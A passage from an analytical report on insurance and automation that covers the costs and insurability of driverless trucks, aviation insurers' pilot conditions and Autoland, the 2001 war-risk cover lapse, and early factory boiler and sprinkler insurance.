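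A carrier would still want to save 1.8% of its costs. Operating margins for general truckload carriers were below 1% in 2025, so the saving would more than double the typical profit until competition forced carriers to pass it on to customers. But a carrier that automates to save on insurance also saves the driver's wages, and that saving alone would have justified the decision.

### How expensive could the insurance get?

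The reverse calculation starts with a driverless truck that is already cheaper and works out how large a premium would cancel the advantage. Bot Auto, a Houston company with 12 self-driving trucks, puts its cost without a human in the cab at $1.89 a mile and compares this with an industry average of $2.26, a gap of 37 cents. Transport Topics' *Bot Auto Executes Fully Autonomous Freight Shipment in Texas* notes that the average is ATRI's figure for 2024.

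If the $1.89 includes the average 2024 premium of 10.2 cents, the premium could rise to 47.2 cents, 4.6 times the average, before Bot Auto lost its cost advantage. If the company instead pays the 20.3 cents typical of small fleets, its premium could rise to 57.3 cents, or 2.8 times as much. If the $1.89 excludes insurance, Bot Auto could pay up to 37 cents for it. In each case, a human driver would be cheaper only if the insurer charged Bot Auto several times the ordinary price.

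How much this proves depends on which costs the $1.89 includes. Axios attached the figure to Bot Auto's first commercial load with no one in the cab, a 230-mile overnight run from Houston to Dallas on 29 April 2026. But the company had already been using it for months. It appears in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Bot Auto Insurance Model Making Autonomous Truck Risk Measurable, Not Theoretical*, which covers an insurance announcement that Rogerson (2025) reported in November 2025 in *Bot Auto insurance deal supports autonomous trucks*. The figure therefore looks like the company's general costing rather than the cost of that trip.

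Bot Auto's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, told The Trucker that the fixed costs of building and validating the system were "largely sunk". A company can reasonably ignore sunk costs when deciding whether to run one more truck, but its investors will eventually want them back. Bot Auto had raised $40 million, according to FreightWaves' *Houston, We Have Liftoff* (2026). That sum comes to about $39 a mile when spread over one year's driving by 12 trucks at the industry's average mileage, and 4 cents a mile when spread over a billion miles.

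Bot Auto's comparison figure for a truck with a person in the cab is also odd. At $3.78 a mile, it is exactly twice the driverless figure, which implies that the driver costs $1.89 a mile, when the industry average is $1.03. Goldman estimates that a driverless truck costs about $8.60 a mile today, far more than Bot Auto's $1.89. If Goldman is right about the industry as a whole, even free insurance would not yet make driverless trucks cheaper than trucks with drivers. Goldman expects them to become cheaper in 2028 and to cost as little as $2 a mile by 2035.

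Insurance matters more once the software company charges for replacing the driver. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 中财网, describes two pricing models for Aurora's self-driving trucks. In the first, Aurora runs the truck, carries the insurance and aims to collect more than $2 a mile. In the second, which Aurora plans to phase in from 2027, customers buy and manage the trucks and pay Aurora more than $0.85 a mile for the driving system.

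A carrier that pays $0.85 a mile instead of $1.028 saves at most 17.8 cents a mile on the driver. A 40% premium cut would increase that saving by almost a quarter, and a premium 2.7 times the current average would eliminate it. If the customer also had to buy the sensors and computers at Goldman's prices, only 3 to 5 cents of the saving would remain, about as much as the premium cut is worth. The truck could still drive through the night, while a human must rest after 11 hours at the wheel, and doubling its mileage could cut the purchase cost by up to 14 cents a mile. Even so, Aurora's future customers will be much less able to afford an expensive policy than Bot Auto's comparison suggests.

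### Fewer crashes, larger claims

Steer's forecast assumes that safer trucks will be cheaper to insure, which recent history gives some reason to doubt. A separate ATRI study of liability insurance, published in May 2026, used data from carriers with more than 105,000 tractor units. Between 2021 and 2024, premiums rose by 18.6% to 10.2 cents a mile, while the crash rate for heavy trucks across the industry fell by 2.6%. Consumer prices rose by about 13% over the same period.

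Premiums rose because the average crash cost more. Liability losses per mile rose 33.1% among the carriers surveyed. If their crash rate fell by 2.6%, as the industry's did, the average cost per crash rose by about 37% (1.331 ÷ 0.974), or roughly 21% after inflation.

The increase was steepest in the upper layers of cover. By 2024 carriers were paying 1.58 cents a mile for the layer that covers losses between $5 million and $10 million, 34% more than in 2021. The next layer up, which ends at $15 million, cost them 1.05 cents, an increase of 45%. An insurer selling the higher layer pays nothing until a loss passes $10 million, the usual threshold for a nuclear verdict. At 1.05 cents a mile, the insurer needs premiums from 476 million miles of driving to cover one full loss of $5 million, even before expenses, which suggests that insurers expect such a loss perhaps once in half a billion miles.

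A loaded truck can weigh 20 times as much as a car, so its crashes are more likely to kill or permanently disable someone. A jury may award damages for decades of medical care and lost earnings, for suffering, and sometimes punitive damages as well. Plaintiffs' lawyers often argue that the carrier hired a bad driver or ignored warning signs, which makes the case about the company's conduct as well as the driver's mistake. Few cases reach a verdict, but both sides have the largest verdicts in mind when they settle.

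ATRI blames much of the increase on what the industry calls social inflation, the growth in payouts beyond ordinary inflation caused by changing attitudes and legal tactics. In *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?*, Lockridge (2026) lists the causes ATRI suspects: advertising by lawyers, outside investors who fund lawsuits, and a courtroom strategy known as the reptile theory. Lawyers using this strategy present a crash as a breach of a safety rule that protects everyone, including the jurors, so that a large award feels like self-defence.

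ATRI belongs to a trade association whose members want limits on such lawsuits, and its own material contains other explanations. Medical care has become more expensive. The rating agency AM Best points to distracted driving, and insurance analysts point to the inexperienced drivers carriers hired during the pandemic freight boom. Insurers also charged too little for years. For every $100 of commercial motor premium, they spent $109.20 on claims and expenses in 2023 and $107.20 in 2024, so some of the recent increase is meant to recover old losses.

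Court awards seem to explain only part of the rise in crash costs, judging by one of ATRI's own figures. ATRI found that the more expensive half of trucking awards has been growing by 5.7% a year. At that rate, awards would rise by 18% in three years, about half the estimated increase in the cost of a crash. However, settlements may have grown faster than awards, and the upper layers rose the most, as they would if very large awards were becoming more common.

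Driverless trucks would remove some of the problems that raise insurance costs and keep others. There would be no driver to text at the wheel, and nobody could accuse the owner of hiring one with a bad record. Crashes would still injure people who need expensive medical care, and a lawyer could argue that the company put unsafe software on the road to save on wages. ATRI found that plaintiffs demand more from large fleets because those fleets have more money, and plaintiffs would have the same reason to demand more from a well-funded technology company. Bot Auto argues that its trucks' detailed logs will settle questions of fault that used to go to court. The logs should do this even when the truck was to blame.

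Rising premiums increase the saving from automating, as in the van example, but the effect in trucking is tiny. The average premium rose by 1.6 cents a mile between 2021 and 2024. With the 40% insurance saving that Steer forecasts, that rise adds only 0.6 cents a mile to the saving from automating, which is too little to make any carrier replace its drivers.

### What fleets bought instead

Carriers responded to expensive insurance in cheaper ways than automation. Many kept more of the risk themselves, and many bought equipment that helps human drivers avoid crashes. Average deployment of forward collision warning rose from 47% in 2021 to 71% in 2024, according to Truck Driver News' *Truck Insurance Rates Up Despite Fewer Crashes, More Safety Tech*. Lane departure warning rose from 39% to 61%, and blind spot detection from 22% to 44%.

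ATRI asked carriers about 12 technologies and found that six had a statistically significant link with lower liability losses per mile. The three not yet mentioned are adaptive cruise control, automated emergency braking and collision mitigation systems. Forward collision warning had the strongest link, which makes sense because failure to stop is one of the most common accusations in truck crash lawsuits.

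Neither road-facing nor driver-facing cameras had a significant link with losses. One possible reason is that 87% of trucks already had road-facing cameras by 2024, which leaves few fleets without them for comparison. Carriers may also install cameras after a run of bad crashes, which would make the cameras look useless even if they helped. People in the industry still value cameras for coaching drivers and for showing in court that someone else caused the crash.

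The same caution applies to the six technologies that did well. A carrier that pays for collision warning probably also trains its drivers better, replaces its trucks sooner and turns away riskier work, any of which could lower its losses. The six results are also not independent evidence, because manufacturers often sell these features together. Collision mitigation systems, for example, usually include both forward warning and automatic braking. A stronger test would be to fit the equipment to a random selection of a carrier's trucks and compare their claims with those of the rest.

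Self-insurance gives large carriers a reason to buy such equipment without waiting for a discount. Every carrier in the study with more than 500 trucks self-insured, and those with more than 1,000 trucks typically paid the first $2 million of each loss. Most fleets with 50 or fewer trucks had an ordinary deductible, typically $7,500. If automatic braking prevents a $400,000 crash, the large carrier saves the full amount, while the small one saves $7,500 and its insurer saves the rest. Any further saving for the small carrier depends on getting a lower premium at renewal.

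At 5.4 cents a mile and 86,000 miles a year, out-of-pocket losses come to about $4,600 per truck a year. Equipment that prevented a fifth of these losses would save about $930 per truck each year. The biggest carriers would save in the same way on driverless trucks that crashed less often, as self-insured robotaxi operators do.

ATRI also found that carriers that kept more risk had lower combined premiums and losses, whatever their size. Among those that reduced their total cover, the combined cost fell by an average of 2.4% in the following year, after inflation. Selection may explain some of this, since carriers that expect few crashes have the most to gain from keeping their own risk. A year is also too short to judge a decision to drop high-level cover, because the carrier saves money until it loses a very large case, such as one for $15 million.

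Small carriers can get a more direct reward from insurers that monitor driving. In October 2025, GEICO and the finance arm of the truck maker Daimler launched a programme that offers savings to small fleets and owner-operators who share driving data from their trucks (GEICO, 2025). Schemes like this make automation a little less attractive, because trucks with careful human drivers also become cheaper to insure.

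### Can a driverless truck get cover?

Federal law requires carriers to have liability insurance (Truckers News, *ATRI study finds insurance rates up 18.6% while crash rates down 2.6%*, 2026). The minimum for a company hauling ordinary freight between states has been $750,000 since the 1980s, and it rises to $5 million for some hazardous cargo. Shippers, and the brokers who match their loads with carriers, commonly require $1 million, and the largest fleets buy the much higher layers of cover in ATRI's study.

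In May 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* that people injured in a crash can bring state negligence claims against a broker that hired an unsafe carrier. Brokers were already struggling to insure themselves, with rates rising and fewer insurers willing to sell, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A broker that books a driverless truck now has to consider how a jury would view that choice, and may well ask the carrier for higher insurance limits.

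Bot Auto still found cover early, even though it had a dozen trucks and almost no claims record. The broker Marsh arranged a programme with an insurer rated A for financial strength, covering motor liability, general liability, property, cargo and inland marine (goods and equipment on the move), with a separate cyber policy. Bot Auto announced it in November 2025, after its first driverless runs around Houston and five months before its first commercial load with nobody in the cab. Neither Heavy Duty Trucking nor Rogerson gives the premium or the coverage limits, so it is unclear whether the insurer charged more because of Bot Auto's short claims record.

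Other operators may find it harder to get insurance. Patrick Thomas of the insurance broker Acrisure told Davis, in *Driverless trucks are here*, that insurers were taking on autonomous fleets only "on a one-off basis". He expected them to ask for higher limits and leave operators with a larger share of each loss. He also said he did not know how to underwrite software.

Aurora warned shareholders in its annual report, quoted by Trucking Dive, that a cyber-attack could lead to "insurance not being available to us on economically feasible terms, or at all". Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that an insurer had turned Aurora down. But the worry is reasonable, because a hacker who took control of one truck might be able to take control of all of them and cause many crashes at once.

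In the same Trucking Dive article, written before Aurora began driverless deliveries in 2025, Rael Morris of the fleet video company Lytx predicted that law, regulation and insurance would delay driverless trucks more than technology would. In its latest delay, Aurora moved its target date for reaching 200 trucks from the end of 2026 to February 2027, but *Aurora’s Driverless Trucks on Pace for 2027 Expansion Target* (Welch, 2026) reported that the company blamed problems with suppliers and had more demand than it could handle.

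### No crashes in 370,000 miles

Aurora says that by April 2026 its trucks had driven more than 370,000 miles without a human driver and without a collision that it attributed to its system. An underwriter can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of such collisions. If something has not happened in N miles, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/N per mile.

The rule follows from the Poisson distribution used earlier in the Waymo calculation. If crashes occur at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of no crashes in N miles is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so a rate above 3/N would have produced at least one crash more than 95% of the time.

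For Aurora, 3 ÷ 370,000 gives an upper limit of about 8 fatal crashes per million miles, or 810 per 100 million. Steer's forecast allows a rough comparison with human drivers. It projects that driverless trucks could prevent up to 490 deaths over 33 billion miles in 2035, or 1.5 per 100 million miles. Driverless trucks cannot prevent more deaths than human drivers would have caused, so the forecast implies a human rate of at least 1.5. Aurora's record is therefore statistically compatible with a fatal crash rate more than 500 times that minimum. Nobody thinks the trucks are that dangerous, but confidence in their safety has to come from testing and engineering because Aurora has driven too few miles to establish it.

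The record is weak evidence even about ordinary crashes. Steer also projects 23,000 fewer crashes over the same 33 billion miles, or 0.7 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 77% chance of covering 370,000 miles without a crash. Counting only crashes that were the truck's fault, as Aurora does, would make a clean record even more likely.

Aurora drove many of those miles under different conditions, so an insurer has to decide how much of the old record still applies. Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Launches Driverless Runs Between Fort Worth and El Paso* reported that the next generation of trucks would run without an observer in the cab, which implies that earlier ones carried one. By the summer of 2026, Aurora had put that new fleet on the road, using a different make of truck and different hardware (Aurora, 2026).

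Aurora would need to drive 200 million miles without a death to show by this method that its fatal crash rate is no higher than 1.5 per 100 million miles. The table shows how long that would take Aurora's planned fleets at the industry's average mileage.

| Aurora's planned fleet | Miles per year | Time to drive 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trucks (February 2027) | 17 million | 12 years |
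| 1,000 trucks (end of 2027) | 86 million | 2.3 years |
| 30,000 trucks (end of 2030) | 2.6 billion | 4 weeks |

Driving day and night could halve these times. But trucks twice as safe as human drivers would still have only a 22% chance of covering 200 million miles without a fatal crash, so Aurora will probably need a longer record that includes some deaths. The insurer of the $10 million to $15 million layer would have to wait even longer. At the current price, premiums from 1,000 trucks would take five and a half years to cover one full loss, and Aurora will probably have replaced the software and sensors before then.

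## Do insurers decide how much automation flies?

Aviation insurers have always had to work with limited data, as Aurora's insurers do now. AVweb's *Turbine Step-Up*, a 2021 guide for private pilots buying their first jet, put the number of aircraft worldwide at about 250,000 and the number of companies insuring them at about a dozen. Three or four big losses can badly upset such an insurer's calculations. Under a Poisson distribution, an insurer that expects 10,000 small claims will typically be off by about 100, or 1%, while one that expects four large claims will typically be off by two, or 50%.

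An aviation policy mainly consists of hull cover, for damage to the aircraft, and liability cover, for harm to passengers and to people and property on the ground. The standard policy excludes war risks, which include terrorism, hijacking and sabotage, so airlines insure against those separately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* (2014). It puts the aviation losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $5.6 billion, adjusted for inflation. *How Smaller Flight Operations Can Mitigate Rising Insurance Premiums* (2024), from NBAA, the US trade body for business aviation, cites a forecast that gross aviation premiums would pass $8 billion that year, a 20-year high, so losses on the scale of 2001 could use up most of the premiums from a good year.

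Because the pool is so small, careful owners also pay for other people's crashes. John Brogan, head of the insurer United States Aircraft Insurance Group, told NBAA (2020) that safety incidents elsewhere in aviation affect every aircraft user.

### Conditions stricter than the law

Because insurers have so few crashes to learn from, they put much of their effort into deciding who may fly. The table compares the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for private owners with the conditions AVweb found insurers setting in 2021. A turboprop is a propeller aircraft with a turbine engine, and a type rating is a qualification to fly one particular model.

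| Situation | US legal minimum | Usual insurer's condition, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First jet | Type rating, then 25 supervised hours if the pilot trained in a simulator | Simulator course, then further flights with a mentor pilot |
| Small turboprop | No type rating | Simulator training at the start and every year |
| First turbine aircraft after age 65 | No upper age limit | Cover unlikely, or only with a second pilot |
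| Liability limit above $20 million in a jet certified for one pilot | One pilot | Two simulator-trained pilots |

Meeting these conditions is expensive. Initial simulator courses started at about $15,000 for turboprops and $30,000 for jets. Cessna's *Transitioning from Piston to Jet in One Step* says a pilot usually needs about 500 hours of flying experience to move up to a jet, and closer to 1,000 to fly one alone. NBAA, an industry group, defers to insurers on how much supervised experience a new pilot of a very light jet needs, and offers its own figures only where the insurer has set none.

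A policy may not cover a crash if the pilot has not met its conditions. In June 2012 a Learjet 60 hit the ground short of the runway at Aspen, Colorado, without injuring any of the eight people aboard. The policy, from XL Specialty, named the two pilots and let others fly on the understanding that "all turbine pilots are going to simulator school" annually for that model, as quoted in Mondaq's *Illinois Appellate Court Grants Summary Judgment to Insurer*. The co-pilot, who was flying, had last attended in May 2010. The owner testified to generally avoiding the expense of this training for part-time pilots.

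A trial judge awarded the owner $3.2 million, reasoning that the co-pilot still had eight months of the policy year left to attend simulator training. The appeal court reversed the award in 2019 because "annually" implied a habit the co-pilot did not have, according to Claims Journal's *Insurer Off the Hook for Claim Because Pilot Skipped Simulator Training* (2019). The law firms Amundsen Davis and Locke Lord describe two more cases in which courts upheld a requirement for training within the previous 12 months.

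A Learjet 60 needs two pilots anyway, so the effect of insurance on crew size is easier to see in jets that the FAA allows one person to fly. The owner of a Cessna Citation CJ1 wrote in *FLYING* magazine in February 2023, in a column republished in Plane & Pilot's *OMG, Insurance!*, that they could no longer get affordable insurance to fly alone because of their age. The owner had almost 7,000 hours of experience, 2,000 of them in that type of jet, and had passed the FAA's single-pilot check a month earlier. The only offer was for nearly $100,000 a year, three times the previous premium and nine times the premium four years earlier. Hiring a co-pilot at $1,500 a day for the 68 days flown in the previous year would have cost $102,000.

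The regulator had approved this pilot to fly alone, so the limit came from the insurer. The insurer pushed the owner towards a second person or a simpler aircraft, rather than more automation.

Prices have since fallen, but some owners still have little choice. In the quotes published in the broker Sunset AIS's *Aircraft Insurance Outlook January 2026* (2026), most premiums for turbine aircraft were lower than before. Yet only the existing insurer offered a quote to a pilot with 1,200 hours who flew a $7 million Phenom 300 alone. The jet's value may have been part of the problem. According to Sunset AIS's *Owner Aircraft Insurance*, most insurers will not on their own cover a single-pilot aircraft worth more than about $6 million, so a second insurer has to take half the risk.

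The safety evidence for these limits is weaker than their strictness suggests. Kingsley (2018), in *Navigating Insurance for Single Pilot Aircraft Operations*, cites an older study in which Citation jets flown by one pilot had 2.7 times as many accidents as those flown by two, and up to 3.7 times as many fatal ones. Other studies found little difference. Kingsley, writing for an insurance broker, says that underwriters take the cautious view when the data conflict. This is a form of the uncertainty charge in the van example, but here customers pay it through training and co-pilots' wages as well as premiums.

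### Does automation earn a discount?

Insurers charge less for jets that always fly with two qualified pilots. *Insuring single-pilot jets with co-pilots*, which a broker wrote in 2025 for AOPA, the US association of private pilots, describes a "substantial premium reduction." If software could do part of the second pilot's job, insurers might offer a similar discount for it.

The nearest candidate is Autoland, an emergency system from the avionics company Garmin. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start automatically. It chooses an airport, warns other aircraft by radio, flies the approach and lands. Garmin introduced it in 2019. According to Cirrus, its Vision Jet became the first jet with FAA-certified Autoland in August 2020. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021) recounts that the European regulator, EASA, had been working with Garmin and the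 FAA on certification since 2017. By May 2025 Cirrus was also delivering the system in its single-engine piston aircraft.

The first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland came on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. The aircraft dated from 1984, and King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had added Autoland in February 2025. The system switched itself on after the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet. FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the two pilots were conscious and let it continue because conditions were difficult. The operator credited the pilots' "exceptional judgment" in a statement quoted by Thurber (2025) in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

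The landing showed that Autoland can work in a real emergency. But it gives underwriters little help in setting premiums, because they can infer almost nothing from one success about how often the system would fail, and the pilots might have landed safely without Autoland.

Claims that Autoland lowers premiums need checking against what insurers charge. Aviation Today's *Global Avionics Round-Up from Aircraft Value News (AVN)* (2024) states that Autoland has lowered premiums for small regional carriers by making flights more reliable in bad weather. That explanation is doubtful because Autoland is for emergencies, and an airline cannot use it for routine landings in fog. In AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland*, the insurance broker Jon Doolittle, asked about a price cut shortly before the first certification, said that "discounts is not a word" underwriters then understood.

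Doolittle was speaking in a hard market, and insurers might have become more generous since. Sunset's quotes for January 2026 allow a rough check. All four owners in the table were experienced pilots. The Vision Jet and the M600 were among the first models sold with Autoland, although older ones lack it. The other two models did not come with it.

| Aircraft | Insured value | Yearly premium | Premium as share of value | Change in premium |
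|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrus Vision Jet | $3.0 million | $22,000 | 0.73% | −22% |
| Piper M600 | $2.5 million | $22,000 | 0.88% | −16% |
| Daher TBM 930 | $3.8 million | $29,000 | 0.76% | −27% |
| Embraer Phenom 100 | $2.3 million | $21,000 | 0.91% | −38% |

Four quotes are too few to rule out a small discount, but they show no sign of a large one. Premiums fell most for the two aircraft without the system, which suggests that a softer market caused the drop.

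Autoland could also justify little more than a small discount. Suppose that incapacitated pilots cause 2% of an insurer's claim costs (an invented figure) and that Autoland prevents all of those crashes. On a $22,000 premium, the fair discount would be at most $440. The system could be worth far more to an older owner if it led an insurer to offer single-pilot cover at all. It is designed for the sudden collapse of the only pilot, and Piper told AVweb that the M600 was already attracting older pilots. An insurer could sensibly relax an age limit long before it cut a price, but none of the conditions described above makes an exception for Autoland.

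The discounts that insurers and brokers advertise mostly reward the pilot. 5X5, which sells cover directly to owners, gives its largest discounts to pilots who share flight data and also rewards regular training, according to 50 Sky Shades' *5x5 launches better approach to aviation insurance*. Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends*, a broker's guide, recommends recent flying, extra training and simpler aircraft to owners who want to pay less.

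The history of the whole-aircraft parachute helps explain this preference. Every Cirrus SR20 and SR22 carries a parachute that can lower the entire aircraft to the ground, yet in their early years these aircraft were no safer than rivals with less safety equipment. FLYING's *Cirrus Rethinks Approach to Transition Training* puts their early record at about 2.6 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, nearly twice the industry average. Cirrus's own slides, in a presentation held by the National Academies, instead describe accident rates similar to those of other aircraft.

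Many pilots died without trying the parachute. Cirrus and its owners' association responded with training that taught pilots to decide before take-off when they would use it, and began to praise pilots who used it. Fatal accidents fell from 16 in 2011 to 3 in 2014, according to AOPA's *How Cirrus radically reduced fatal accidents*. The fleet flew more than a million hours in 2014, so the rate was at most about 0.3 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours.

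The parachute saves lives when pilots use it. *Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident* examined 268 accidents between 2001 and 2016. Of the 211 in which the parachute did not open, 38.9% were fatal, compared with 14.0% of the 57 in which it did. The odds that an accident was fatal were therefore about 3.9 times as high without the parachute, and 13.1 times as high after the study adjusted for other factors. The adjustment probably raised the figure so much because many accidents without a parachute were minor runway mishaps in which nobody needed one.

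Besides making better use of the parachute, pilots were apparently avoiding more emergencies. AOPA's *Accident at the intersection* (2014) added fatal accidents to successful parachute landings to count how often pilots got into serious trouble. The total was 13 in both 2011 and 2012, 7 in 2013, and 7 in 2014 by the time of writing.

An insurer that had cut its price when Cirrus fitted the parachute would have done so a decade too early. The financial benefit is still mixed, because a parachute landing may avoid several death claims but can leave the insurer paying for a wrecked aircraft. A Cirrus executive also told AOPA that the parachute lets owners fly at night and in weather that other single-engine pilots avoid, which offsets some of the safety gain. Cirrus has relied more on its training than its equipment to win over underwriters. The company told AVweb that brokers familiar with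 the training programme could arrange affordable cover for new Vision Jet owners, though that is the manufacturer's account.

### Seven days' notice

In September 2001 airlines nearly lost the cover that aircraft lessors require, which would have stopped most of the world's flights.

Before the attacks, war cover cost airlines about 2 cents per passenger, according to FlightGlobal. Insurers could cancel it at seven days' notice, and did so on 17 September. They offered replacement cover for third-party damage at $1.25 per passenger, but only up to $50 million. Lessors and banks required at least $1 billion. Wastnage, reporting at the time, put the usual contractual minimum at about $750 million, but on either figure the new policies alone were not enough. An airline that flew without adequate cover would breach its leases, and many European governments questioned whether it could keep its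 right to fly, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)574* (2001).

The loss of cover did not ground the airlines, contrary to Trout and colleagues' account, because the US, Britain and the rest of the European Union announced emergency help over the weekend before the cover lapsed. According to Insurance Journal, this help averted "a global grounding of most flights". Aircraft did stay on the ground that month for other reasons. The US closed its airspace for several days, and the Commission estimated that demand in the United States then fell by around 75%.

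In the rescue, governments restored the missing limit by covering losses above $50 million for $7.50 per departure. On a flight with 100 passengers, an airline would have paid $125 for the first $50 million of cover and $7.50 for everything above it, so governments were clearly not charging a commercial price. Private insurers soon offered full cover again, at about $3.10 per passenger in October 2001 and $2.25 a few months later. Airlines complained bitterly, but ticket prices could absorb these sums. Swiss, which had been paying for its own cover since December 2001, was still flying in 2002 when it told Insurance Journal that its premiums had risen 600%.

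High insurance premiums have helped stop some flights. The Congressional Research Service reports that in January 1991, just before the US-led attack on Iraq, the premium for a flight to or from Israel rose from $6,000 to $125,000. With 300 passengers, that is a rise from $20 to about $417 each. Trans World Airlines and Pan Am suspended their services, while Tower Air kept flying with government insurance. The airlines also faced the threat of missiles and terrorism, so the premium was not their only reason to stop.

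The US government kept selling war cover to airlines until December 2014, and private insurers had returned by then. It can still insure an airline for up to 90 days at the old premium if the airline's insurer cancels, according to the FAA's *Aviation Insurance*. Some researchers now propose a government backstop for AI catastrophes too.

### Fewer pilots, or none

The 2001 withdrawal also led Europe to make aviation insurance compulsory. The European Commission's *On insurance requirements for air carriers and aircraft operators*, the proposal for what became Regulation 785/2004, starts from the sudden loss of cover. The minimum cover rises with the aircraft's weight, as a broker explained to NBAA (2023). Aircraft under 500 kg, which include nearly all drones, need at least 0.75 million special drawing rights (an international reserve unit), or roughly $1 million, of cover for harm to third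 parties. The regulation exempts model aircraft under 20 kg, but many European countries require cover for lighter drones under their own laws.

Some insurers sell drone cover by the hour or by the flight, which suits a surveyor who works only a few days a month. It also gives the insurer a record of how much each drone flies, a measure of use that US crash reports on robotaxis lack. For most drone work, though, insurance is a routine expense, and the aviation authority sets the limits. Under EU rules, an operator generally needs official permission to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, even if the flight is insured.

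The same is true of larger cargo aircraft with nobody aboard. Removing the crew removes their injury claims, but the insurer still covers the aircraft, its freight and anyone it might hit. A US company must first get the FAA to certify the aircraft and approve the operation. Brown & Brown lists collision avoidance technology and stricter security vetting among the requirements in new frameworks for commercial drone operators and air taxis.

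Regulators also decide how many pilots an airliner carries. US and European rules require at least two in large passenger jets. Manufacturers have explored leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025, research commissioned by EASA concluded that nobody could yet show that this is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Pilots' unions in Europe and the United States oppose the idea, arguing that a second pilot catches mistakes and can take over if the first falls ill. The unions also have jobs to protect, but the EASA research supports their caution.

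If regulators let airlines fly without a co-pilot, the ordinary insurance premium would be unlikely to stop them from doing so. The world's airlines paid about $2.3 billion for basic insurance in 2011, or $60 per flight, according to a European Union study cited by the Congressional Research Service. A co-pilot who costs $100 an hour (an invented figure) would add $200 to the cost of a two-hour flight. The premium would have to more than quadruple to cancel out the saving from dropping the co-pilot.

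Insurers could still refuse the liability limits that airlines need, and their treatment of private jets suggests they might. AVweb found that insurers required a second trained pilot when an owner wanted more than $20 million of liability cover. Airline pilots are professionals with far better safety records than private owners, but in 2001 lessors were asking airlines to carry 50 times that amount.

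## How did insurers change safety and automation in factories?

Factory insurers set conditions for machinery decades before anyone insured an aircraft, and some sent their own engineers to check it. They had good reason to, because steam boilers could explode. A boiler holds pressurized water far above its normal boiling point. If a seam gives way, much of the water turns to steam almost at once and can throw the boiler through the factory wall. In the 1850s, a boiler exploded in the United States almost once every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. In 1865, an explosion on the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people. Most people dismissed such disasters as acts of God.

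### Inspecting the boiler

Members of the Polytechnic Club, a discussion group in Hartford, Connecticut, thought that regular inspection could prevent boiler explosions. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company to sell inspection and insurance together. Munich Re, the German reinsurer that now owns Hartford, explains that the insurance gave owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected. It also guaranteed the inspector's work, since Hartford would have to pay for damage caused by a crack that the inspector missed.

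The idea of combining boiler inspection with insurance came from England. An association in Manchester had inspected boilers since 1855 without insuring them, and in 1859 another company began offering both, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916. Hartford at first charged 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured each year. A factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year at a pressure of 80 pounds per square inch, and up to $60 at higher pressures.

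By Fitch's time, boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects and judged about 184,000 of them dangerous. In 1915 alone, they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

These figures show how much the inspectors found, but not how many explosions they prevented. By 1913, premiums had fallen to an average of less than 1% of the sum insured, but this doesn't show that boilers had become safer. Owners were buying far more cover for each boiler, and an inspection costs about the same whether the policy is for $750 or $5,000, so the percentage would have fallen even if the boilers had been as dangerous as before.

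Most railway locomotive boilers were uninsured, which makes them a useful comparison. They had a very bad accident record, and federal regulators began to require approval of their design, construction and inspection. Writing a few years later, Fitch saw a noticeable fall in explosions in the most recent year or two of figures. The period is short, but the fall suggests that inspection can work without an insurer.

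Safety laws also applied to factory owners who would never have bought a policy. In 1905 a boiler explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted rules for boiler construction two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states could adopt. Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn't be HSB* credits Hartford with earlier specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. Hartford's engineers probably influenced the later rules, but better steel and boiler design would also have reduced explosions.

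### Mills that insured each other

Safe factories did not automatically get cheaper insurance. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, altered it to reduce the risk of fire and asked for a lower premium. The insurer refused, according to FM's *Our history*, although the changes reduced the losses it could expect to cover. According to Hagley, a museum and library of business history, rates were rising that year for every mill owner, whatever their past losses.

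Allen and other mill owners responded by setting up a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If fires cost less than expected, the members got some of their premiums back as dividends, so they had a reason to check each other's mills as well as their own.

Edward Atkinson ran one of these companies, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, from 1878. In *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900), he reports that the early mutuals charged three-quarters of the rate ordinary insurers charged for the same property. In 1850 and 1851 the company collected $33,320 for $3.3 million of cover, or about 1%. Some storehouses paid as little as 0.4%, and certain mills paid 1.5%.

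Atkinson began by cancelling policies on mills that the company could not bring up to standard. He arranged inspections every three months instead of about once a year. He sorted past losses by type of risk and found that claims had used up more than 60% of the premiums in one class but only 10% in another. The company raised rates in the worst classes and required better protection.

The most important condition was installing automatic sprinklers, which open when heat melts a piece of solder and can put out a fire before anyone notices it. Factories were getting larger and their machines faster, and Atkinson believed that the mutuals would collapse unless they could control the added fire risk. In 1880 he decided to make sprinklers a condition of cover, "cost what it might", although two of his colleagues opposed them outright. Members had done more than half the installation work within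 ten years and finished it within twenty. The requirement made it possible for the mutuals to keep insuring factories as they grew larger and their machines faster.

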